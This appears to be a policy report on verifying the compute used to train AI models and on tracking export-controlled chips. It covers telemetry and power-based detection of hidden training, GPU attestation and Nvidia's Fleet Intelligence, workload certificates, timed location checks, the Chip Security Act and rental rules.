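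AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case of a system that used most of its computation to generate training data. The Joint Research Centre estimates that generating each move took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹ FLOP. An auditor who counted only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

The European Commission requires providers to count the computation used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the computation for all 100 counts. If the model being trained generates the samples and they are equally long, then per parameter and per token of sample length, generation takes 2 × 100 = 200 operations and one round of training takes 6 × 10 = 60. Applying the formula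 6 × parameters × tokens to the training data alone would capture only 60 of these 260 operations, or 23%.

Counting every chip-hour overstates the compute used for training. The Commission lets providers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the attempts. All of this work may run on the same cluster and under the same account as the training run. Slurm can distinguish it from the training run only if users submit it as separate jobs and label them honestly.

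### Recognising training from physical signals

Several recent experiments have tried to detect training without relying on job labels. This is plausible because training has a distinctive repeating pattern. Each step runs the model forwards and backwards and then updates its parameters, and the chips in a large run have to wait for one another between steps.

#### Readings from the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types. It uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari developed it with readings taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. It correctly separated training from other work 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work.

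A 3% false-alarm rate is high for a large data centre. If 10,000 chips were all running inference, about 300 would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment. A regulator would need to wait for repeated alarms from the same group of chips before sending an inspector.

Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways, and tested the classifier on each type of disguise after developing it on the others. It did best on training that used several GPUs, recognising at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because large runs always use many chips, although the tests used at most eight. The classifier did worst when the person disguising the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, catching between 43% and 87% of it.

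These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company could use the method to check a customer who controls only the programs on a rented machine. A regulator checking the cloud company would have a harder task, because the company's software collects the readings and could replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could rely on the readings in that case only if the chip protected and signed them.

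#### Probes and power meters

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without relying on the operator's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. They then tried four ways of disguising the training. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

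Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a different approach that fits well with job records. The operator declares what a chip is doing, the verifier records the electric current that work draws, and a monitor raises an alarm when the current stops matching that record. In a test on one H200 with a small model of 168 million parameters, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

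The method's reliability depends on the reference recordings. If the verifier forgot to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. But some faulty references made the monitor miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. An operator could cause this deliberately by running training while the verifier makes the recordings. Testing the monitor on known training exposed one faulty reference, but this test does not catch every kind of corruption.

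Putting a probe on every GPU would be expensive and would require access to the servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single meter on a building's power supply. The method looks for the roughly once-a-second cycle of a large training run and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

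These figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, so readings from a real building may be harder to interpret. Other machines with a similar cycle also set off the alarm. A meter that detects one dominant training run doesn't reveal which customer started it or how large the AI model is.

#### Network traffic

Traffic between servers can help show which chips are working on the same job. Jiang and colleagues built a system that reads the records of network switches. Chips that exchange data during training belong to the same job, so the system groups every communicating pair and then merges groups that share the same servers. They demonstrated this grouping on clusters with 2,880 GPUs, part of a larger production platform, and report 100% accuracy in identifying training jobs from one minute of traffic. The system also reconstructed the timing of training steps to within 0.3%.

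The experiment shows that a cloud company can use network traffic to work out which chips are cooperating, without a customer's job records. An auditor could compare those groups of chips with Slurm's list of jobs. If 40 supposedly unrelated jobs were exchanging data at every step, the auditor would have good reason to treat them as one run. The experiment did not test whether traffic can be used to distinguish training from inference, because the system was designed to find the causes of slow training and the platform existed for training.

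None of these experiments tested a detector on a real run that used thousands of chips and whose operator was trying to hide it. They provide stronger evidence that false job labels can be caught than that a regulator could do without job records. The signals also give little information about a run's total size. To calculate that, an auditor still needs to know how many chips the run used and for how many hours.

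### What common ownership could add

Nvidia now develops both Slurm and DCGM, the tool that reads its chips' counters. It could attach Slurm's job number to each reading and store the chips' average activity in the job record. The auditor could then use a measurement instead of a guess. If measured utilisation in the Llama run was between 30% and 40%, the estimate would narrow from 2.2–5.5×10²⁵ FLOP to 3.3–4.4×10²⁵, which is within the Commission's 30% margin.

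Nvidia could also define one record format for Slurm and Run:ai. It might include the number format, an ID shared by all the jobs in one training run, and the job's purpose, chosen from a list such as training, generating data for training, and serving users. Users could enter false information, but software could flag jobs whose stated purpose didn't match the chip's readings. A cloud company could run this check on its customers' jobs without looking at their code. For reinforcement learning, the shared ID would let an auditor count the jobs that generated data together with the training jobs that used it.

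Nvidia's ownership makes this work easier to coordinate, but other organisations could do much of it. Slurm's code is public, so a standards body or a group of laboratories could write the same format, and a regulator could require operators to use it. These outside organisations would have more trouble interpreting the counters, because Nvidia decides what each one measures and can change it in a new generation of chips. On a cluster with AMD's chips, Slurm would still record the chips and hours, but the utilisation figure would have to come from AMD's tools.

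A better record format would not give Nvidia access to operators' records. A regulator that wanted to check a developer's reported 10²⁵ FLOP would still have to ask the companies that hold those records, and most of the reporting duties now in force apply only to the developer.

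## What a chip can prove about the workload running on it

An operator can edit a scheduler's job records or give an auditor false telemetry. A statement that a chip has signed with its own secret key is much harder to forge. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can produce such statements, and the company runs a service that checks them. But the statements describe the condition of the chip and its firmware, while a regulator mostly wants to know about the job.

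### How a GPU attests

A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. With details that Nvidia and Intel publish, it runs as follows:

1. The party that wants evidence sends the server a random number, known as a nonce. The reply must contain the same number, so an operator can't reuse an old reply.
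2. The driver passes the request to a control processor on the GPU, which gathers measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. A measurement is typically a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key stored on the chip.
4. The verifier checks that the chip's certificate leads back to Nvidia's root of trust and that Nvidia has not revoked it. It then checks the signature.
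5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that an unaltered chip should produce.
6. The verifier issues a signed verdict, which other parties can use without repeating the checks.

According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference values, the GPU measures the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state after start-up, some settings that change while it runs, and the small programs that the driver loads onto it. Intel (2026) publishes a sample verdict for Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. For each chip, it gives the model, a unique identity number, and the driver and firmware versions. It also shows that debugging was off, the measurements matched and the certificates were valid, but it does not describe the customer's program.

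The check also doesn't cover some of Nvidia's own software. The developer who started the forum thread had altered the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and the GPU still passed. According to the reply, the GPU's signature covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver directly. Covering the driver requires attesting the software on the server's CPU as well.

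### Who holds the keys and reference values

| Item | Who holds or supplies it |
|---|---|
| Private key that signs the GPU's measurements | The GPU itself |
| Root of trust behind the GPU's certificate | Nvidia |
| Reference values | Nvidia, which generates and signs them when it builds drivers and firmware |
| Information on revoked certificates | Nvidia |
| Key that signs the verdict on the GPU | Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service |
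| Verdict on an Intel CPU | Intel |

Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can check a server's CPU and GPUs in one request. Intel examines the CPU evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Intel then checks Nvidia's signature on the result and copies the result into its own signed verdict. For the GPU, Intel's signature therefore means only that Nvidia approved the chip. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no verdict for the request.

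Intel also offers a local verifier, which compares the GPU's measurements without sending them to Nvidia but still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A regulator that ran every comparison on its own computers would therefore still depend on Nvidia to say which firmware is genuine.

Anyone can inspect those reference values. A wiki page at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, explains how to download them for Nvidia's GPUs, network cards and switches. A regulator could keep copies and notice if Nvidia changed one. However, a fingerprint identifies a version of the firmware but doesn't show what that version does. If Nvidia released firmware with a hidden function and published a matching reference value, every chip that ran it would pass the check.

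The arrangement also gives Nvidia information about its customers' hardware. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the Remote Attestation Service says the company collects the IP address and unique identity of GPUs that use the service, and deletes the data once they are no longer needed. So Nvidia can learn when a particular chip used the service, which a regulator might find useful, though an operator might dislike it.

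### Fleet Intelligence as a working example

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service, brings attestation to ordinary clusters. Its agent, a read-only program, builds on GPUd, a monitoring tool from Lepton AI. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Operators can see what the agent sends by inspecting the code or saving a sample of the output.

The agent collects readings on power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory, errors and the links between chips, and on the server's processor, disks and network. By default it sends them once a minute. It works with any scheduler because it reads the machine directly. The list of components on Nvidia's *Configuration* page has no entry for Slurm or any other scheduler, so Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU was busy but not which job was using it.

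The agent also requests an attestation from each GPU every 24 hours. The operator can shorten the interval to five minutes or turn attestation off. The evidence goes to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail result that appears in the operator's inventory. An auditor could look back over a long period because Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

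#### Signed checks and unsigned telemetry

The integrity check is stronger evidence than the telemetry. Nvidia says the chip signs the integrity measurements but doesn't describe any signature on the telemetry. Nvidia's *Architecture* page shows the telemetry passing from the GPU through the driver and Nvidia's management software before it reaches the agent. Because the integrity check doesn't examine the driver, an operator could alter the driver to report false power or utilisation figures, and the chip could still pass the check every day.

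#### Which chips it can attest

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and newer chips, such as Vera Rubin. A Hopper chip can send telemetry but gets no integrity check. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide adds that attestation applies only to systems outside confidential-computing mode.

Hopper chips support attestation, and Intel's service accepts evidence from H100s in confidential-computing mode. An operator with H100s, ordinary Blackwell servers and confidential Blackwell servers would therefore need more than one system to attest them all. For H100s in ordinary mode, Fleet Intelligence would give an auditor only unsigned readings.

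#### Signed inventory reports

Nvidia can sign an operator's inventory report, and recommends signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance. A regulator can verify the signature with free software. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

The signature doesn't prove that the inventory is complete. Operators choose which machines to enrol, and Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives a one-line command for withdrawing a machine. Operators can also limit a report to certain sites, groups or dates before downloading it. Nvidia does not publish the signatures in a public log, so a regulator can't look up which other reports the operator obtained. An auditor would need to compare the report with something the operator did not prepare, such as sales records or a count of the machines in the building.

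### Why genuine firmware doesn't identify the job

The same firmware can run a training job, a chatbot or a weather model. Nvidia generates its reference values when it builds the driver and firmware, usually before the customer has written their program. The customer's job therefore has no reference value, and measuring more of the firmware wouldn't provide one.

A chip that passes a firmware check at noon on Monday and again at noon on Tuesday might have run different firmware overnight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that checks built into a chip need certain firmware to be present continuously, and suggests several ways to establish this. The chipmaker could remove the option to turn off secure boot, the feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. The chip could contain a counter that advances whenever it runs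 without approved firmware, or a verifier could send challenges at random times.

These measures would show that the same firmware stayed in place. To learn about the job, the verifier needs evidence from the software running above the firmware.

### How confidential computing gets closer to the job

Confidential computing covers some of that software. On a server with an Intel CPU, a technology called TDX runs the customer's virtual machine (a self-contained software computer) in encrypted memory. The CPU measures the software that the virtual machine loads at launch and signs the result. The GPU attests separately and, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after its attestation succeeds. A remote party can therefore confirm that a particular software image started on a machine with genuine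 GPUs.

A regulator could use this to check a declared program. The developer would hand over the software image, the regulator would calculate its fingerprint, and the CPU would sign the fingerprint of the image it loaded. If the two fingerprints matched, the developer had started the declared software.

Matching fingerprints don't always show what the software did. Many AI programs can either train a model or run one, depending on a settings file they read after launch. If that file is not part of the measured image, the fingerprint is the same in both cases. The regulator would have to read the program and check that it accepts only permitted settings, or that it measures and reports every file it loads.

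#### Binding data to a program

Encryption can restrict data to approved programs. The owner of a dataset encrypts it and leaves the key with a separate service, which releases the key only to software that passes attestation. Trustee, an open-source program, provides this service for workloads on Kubernetes. In the set-up that Nvidia describes, Trustee relies on Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service to verify the GPUs.

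The same approach lets two parties use each other's secrets without seeing them. A developer could supply a model and a regulator could supply a confidential safety test. Both would inspect the program that combines the two, and the hardware would sign the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute piloted this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They note that the regulator could limit the output to pass or fail, which would reveal little about the developer's secrets.

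Confidential computing also makes other monitoring harder. Nvidia's profiling tool normally lets an engineer trace each piece of work on a GPU, but disables tracing in confidential mode because the trace might leak protected data. An auditor would then depend more on what the customer's software reports about itself and on coarse signals such as power use.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues outline how hardware could produce a workload certificate. When loading a job, the developer declares whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. System software on the servers, which secure boot protects from being replaced, compares this declaration with the code and with how data moves. In training, for example, data moves across the cluster as chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights.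 The hardware then signs a certificate that could contain fingerprints of the code, the data and the finished model, along with the GPU-hours used.

Certificates could help an auditor piece together a training run that Slurm records as dozens of separately named jobs. If each certificate contained fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of its job, the auditor could match the final fingerprint of one job to the first fingerprint of the next and add up the computation for the whole run. A developer could prevent a match by altering the saved weights between jobs, so the software would also have to certify any program that changed them.

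A limited version of the idea already exists as open-source software, according to Baker and colleagues. A full version would also need to stop a developer from hiding certificates. The chips could count the certificates they have signed, using storage that only lets the count increase. Alternatively, the verifier could use the certificates for compute accounting, since a missing certificate would leave some of the cluster's GPU-hours unexplained.

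#### What still has to work

The hardest software problem is checking the declaration when the developer is trying to deceive the verifier. The system software can't safely treat the files entering a cluster as the training data or the largest output as the model, because a developer could generate training data within the cluster or encode weights inside output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

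Counting the computation is also difficult. Ansari notes that the H100 already contains counters for operations, memory traffic and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so they offer weak protection against someone trying to understate the total. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

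All of this depends on the security of the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. A firmware update can fix some flaws, but nobody can change code stored permanently in the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Physical attacks have undermined some attestation schemes. Intel and AMD have replied that their protections are not meant to stop such attacks. That may satisfy a customer whose cloud company keeps strangers out of the building, but it is much less reassuring to a regulator who suspects the cloud company itself, which has physical access to the machines. Baker and colleagues suggest adding cameras that reveal tampering and inspecting a random sample of chips.

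### From one server to thousands of linked chips

A large training run depends on the connections between chips, and current attestation covers these less well than it covers the chips. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested confidential computing on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs. The server can give a customer a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs, which exchange data through switches. The operator runs the software that controls them. The customer can attest the CPU's protected environment and the GPUs, but not the switch software, its settings or the routes it has programmed.

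Nvidia has since enlarged the protected group. VentureBeat reports that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. A cluster of 8,000 GPUs would still need 112 such racks. In a June 2026 talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a way to extend confidential computing across several servers. They also described problems that companies still have to solve together, such as how to bind separate components into one trusted system.

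Without that binding, an operator could cheat with a relay. A server with an altered GPU would forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which would sign a valid reply, and the verifier would credit that reply to the wrong server. The unique identity numbers would help the verifier notice if one chip answered for two servers, but they wouldn't help if the operator kept a genuine spare for each altered chip.

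An operator could also mix chips that log their work with chips that don't. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check the credentials of the chips it communicates with before joining a cluster. The main CPU could also list every chip's identity in the certificate, so an addition or omission would be visible. Nobody has demonstrated this on a large training run.

Even 8,000 valid certificates might not show whether the chips trained one large model or a thousand small ones. To show this, the certificates would have to identify the shared weights or the communication between servers. Network records like those Jiang and colleagues used to group chips into jobs could provide a second check, though the operator holds those too.

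### A worked example: 8,000 chips and a week of inference

Suppose a Slurm record lists 8,000 B300s as running inference for a week, or about 1.3 million chip-hours. Yin and Wang measured about 1,570 teraFLOP/s on a B300 for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. If the job was really training and averaged 40% of that rate, it performed about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. At that pace, a run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in between three and four weeks.

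An auditor could ask for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm record | The operator's database contains a one-week job on these servers with the label "inference" | Whether the record is true |
| Fleet Intelligence telemetry | The servers reported certain levels of power, memory use and network traffic | Whether the operator altered the readings |
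| Fleet Intelligence integrity check | Each enrolled chip was a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware at about seven moments in the week | What the chip ran, and its condition between checks |
| Confidential-computing attestation | Known software images started on the servers, with genuine GPUs in confidential mode | What the software did with files it loaded later, and whether the servers worked together |
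| Workload certificates, if developers can make them reliable | Which code, data and model the chips used, whether they trained the model, and for how many GPU-hours | Whether the operator had other chips that the auditor did not know about |

Under today's arrangements, the auditor would probably start by matching the server names in Slurm to those in Fleet Intelligence's inventory, which should contain 8,000 different GPU identities. With the default settings, each chip would have about seven integrity results, or 56,000 in total. If all of them were passes, the auditor would know a great deal about the hardware but nothing more about whether the "inference" label was accurate.

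Fleet Intelligence attests only machines outside confidential mode, so the auditor could not use both its integrity check and confidential-computing attestation on the same server. If the operator had used confidential computing, the auditor could examine the software images instead. Intel allows at most eight GPUs per request, so attesting the whole cluster once through its service would take at least 1,000 requests. The auditor would then need the source code behind each image.

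The telemetry might be the most useful clue to the type of workload. If it showed the regular pauses typical of training, the auditor would want to check them against a power meter outside the operator's control.

### How much performance it costs

Basic monitoring uses little of a server's capacity. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence's agent should use less than 1% of a server's processor and under 500 megabytes of memory. Confidential computing has more overhead, and the amount depends heavily on the workload and software.

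| Test | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | B300 | 0.2% |
| Inference with well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Inference with unsuitable settings or software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Inference with a widely used program, vLLM | B300 | 13–27% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang. Their tests used different models and software, so the higher inference overhead on the B300 doesn't mean the newer chip is worse at confidential computing. In both sets of tests, arithmetic on the GPU ran at almost full speed and the delays came from moving data.

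Much of the inference slowdown in confidential mode is avoidable. Programs such as vLLM save time by sending many small pieces of data between the CPU and GPU at once, but in confidential mode these transfers must run one at a time. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost performance in one test by changing a single setting. A more extensive change recovered up to 92%, though they could not repeat that test before returning the B300s.

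The slowdown in training is harder to remove, because the GPUs must encrypt the updates they exchange at every step. For a cluster of 8,000 GPUs, a loss of 10–13% would be like switching off 800 to 1,040 of them. The true loss could be higher, because neither study measured traffic between servers, which is heavy in a run of that size. Nvidia advertises "near-native performance" at the scale of a rack on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page.

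A developer that wants to protect its model from a cloud company may accept this drawback. A developer that trains in its own data centre has less reason to, unless a regulator requires it or offers something in return, such as fewer inspections.

### Linking a job to a chip's signature

A scheduler could connect its job records to attestation without changing the chip. When a job started, the auditor would supply a random number. A script on each server would combine it with the job ID and the list of servers, hash the result, and send the hash to the GPU as the nonce. The GPU would sign the hash along with its firmware measurements. The script would do the same when the job ended.

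The auditor would then have a signature from every chip, each referring to the same job. Slurm can already run scripts before and after a job, so an operator could set this up without Nvidia's help. The signatures would make it harder to invent a job later or to change the list of chips. But they would show only that those chips responded at the start and end of the job. The operator runs the script, and could run something else on the chips in between.

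Stronger evidence would require new firmware. The scheduler would give the GPU a job number, and the GPU would count its operations until the job ended, then sign the job number and the total together. Only Nvidia can approve such firmware for its chips, so its approval would be needed no matter who owned Slurm.

Owning both products would save Nvidia some time. Its engineers could agree on the format among themselves and test the two halves together on chips that outsiders don't yet have. However, common ownership would do most to speed up the scheduler's half, which already takes less time. Slurm has a major release every six months, whereas the estimate Ansari cites for secure on-chip mechanisms starts at 18 months.

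An open interface could do the same for more clusters. Nvidia would publish the commands for starting and ending a count, and any scheduler could use them. NVFlare, Nvidia's open-source software for training a model across several organisations, has a similar design. Its *Confidential Computing* page describes separate modules that collect attestation evidence from AMD and Intel CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Microsoft's cloud. With an equivalent design for schedulers, AMD could supply a module for its GPUs, and OpenAI could link its jobs to chip signatures without adopting Slurm.

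Agreeing on a standard could take a long time. Nertney and Gilson report that companies implement attestation inconsistently and that standards for attestation policies have gaps. Nvidia might well have a version working in Slurm before an industry group finished its specification. A regulator could accept evidence from that early version and require Nvidia to publish the interface by a fixed date. Without a published interface, operators might have to choose Nvidia's scheduler to get the best evidence from Nvidia's chips.

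## Checking where chips are and who is using them

The key that lets a chip prove its identity can also help show where the chip is. American companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to avoid this by buying chips in another country and shipping them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export rules within the US Commerce Department, therefore wants to know whether chips have stayed with their approved buyers. Since 19 November 2026, its rules have also covered who rents computing power on these chips.

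### Measuring distance by response time

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km between the server and the chip:

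maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

The true distance is usually well below the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, routers delay the signal, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays widen the circle in which the chip might be, but the chip is still inside it. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make a signal from Hong Kong arrive sooner than the distance allows.

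A chip on a slow connection may still fail to prove that it is in the right country, even if its operator is honest. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth. The chip has to sign quickly, and the verifier needs servers fairly close to the places it wants to check.

The verifier should also allow for routes faster than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, so a smuggler with a private microwave link could beat the fibre limit. Using the speed of light raises the limit to 150 km per millisecond:

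| Round trip to Singapore | Limit for fibre | Limit at the speed of light | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The method is much better at ruling out distant countries than at telling neighbours apart. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and an extra 30 km adds only 0.3 ms to the round trip. Using servers in several cities would narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. A rough answer may be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China.

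#### Why the chip itself has to sign

If chips didn't have to sign their replies, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Hong Kong. That computer can't produce the chip's signature, so if one is required, it would have to forward the challenge to Hong Kong and return the signed reply, which would add at least 26 ms over fibre.

This protection works only while the key stays inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart identified key extraction as a weakness. A smuggler who extracted the key could keep a copy in Singapore and answer from there. The verifier also needs a list of the chips each customer bought, or nobody would notice a chip that never replied. A reply shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the verifier has to keep checking.

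### How Nvidia's optional tool became compulsory

In December 2025, Nvidia described an optional service that would help data centres keep their GPUs running. Customers would install the software themselves. They could then view their machines by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology.

The service, by then called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use the service. It now described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress (ABC News, *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export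 control compliance*, 2026). Bloomberg called the programme a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026).

#### How good is the location evidence?

Nvidia does not explain in the announcement how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location, and the reliability of the evidence depends on the method. If the location comes from the zone in which the customer enrolled the machine, it is only the customer's claim. If it comes from the machine's internet address, an operator could fake it by sending the traffic through a server in another country. A timed and signed reply would be much harder to fake.

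Nvidia already has much of what it would need to locate chips by timing their replies. In Fleet Intelligence's integrity check, the GPU signs a response to a random number, and Nvidia could time a similar exchange from servers in several cities. But the check doesn't cover older chips such as the H100. Unless Nvidia extended it, this method couldn't locate an H100 even in a building where it could locate newer chips. BIS should therefore ask which method produced a location before relying on it.

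#### Coverage

When Nvidia announced the requirement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia did not say how many it has sold, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If each of the 100,000 GPUs had the power of two or three H100s, they would make up 1% to 1.5% of that total. The total includes chips from Google and other makers, but even if Nvidia's chips accounted for only half of it, Fleet Intelligence would cover 2% to 3% of Nvidia's share.

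The new requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out many customers. An American neocloud is exempt, apparently even if its data centre is in Malaysia. So are companies, universities and governments that run chips for their own use. Amazon, Microsoft and other large cloud companies are not usually counted as neoclouds, and Nvidia does not define the term in its announcement. It also does not give a starting date.

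These gaps matter because smugglers can choose whom to buy from. Neither a front company posing as an ordinary business nor a distributor that resold servers before anyone switched them on would be a neocloud. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, which could catch some of these cases.

Operators can still withdraw machines from Fleet Intelligence, so Nvidia's main power over them is that most want to buy more chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A smuggler who already had enough chips would not have this reason to cooperate.

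### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would require location checks for exported chips. Industry groups opposed the bill, though Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Covered chips would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman, who has no legal background, counts about four options, including timed location checks and periodic inspections at the buyer's site. One would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose which.

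The Commerce Department could therefore accept Fleet Intelligence, demand a stronger method based on timed replies, or rely on inspectors without changing the chips. The bill requires the mechanism to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. A chipmaker could use that wording to argue for a weaker method by saying a better one was not ready.

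Rehman objects to requiring only "periodic" inspections. If an operator knows when the inspectors are coming, it can bring missing chips back for the day or move incriminating equipment out. Random visits at short notice would make this harder, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors already make them.

The committee's deadlines are longer than those in the version of May 2025:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
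|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms that the department finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

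These dates are deadlines, and the Commerce Department could act sooner. It would also be allowed to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that this should be required, because the record could later help verify an international treaty.

The bill would cover more customers than Nvidia's requirement does. It would apply to any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would cover a foreign university as well as a neocloud. It would also apply to AMD's chips if they met the definition. But it would probably not cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

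#### Its place in the defence bill

The bill's supporters hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

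In November, Rehman wrote that negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act and that the final text of the defence bill was due in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China. His support improved the prospects for chip controls in general, but Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, so none of its deadlines had started.

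### Why a chip's location doesn't show who is using it

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. For years, renting them was legal under American export rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

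BIS has now narrowed that position with a new rule, which it says is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS will accept public comments until 19 January 2027.

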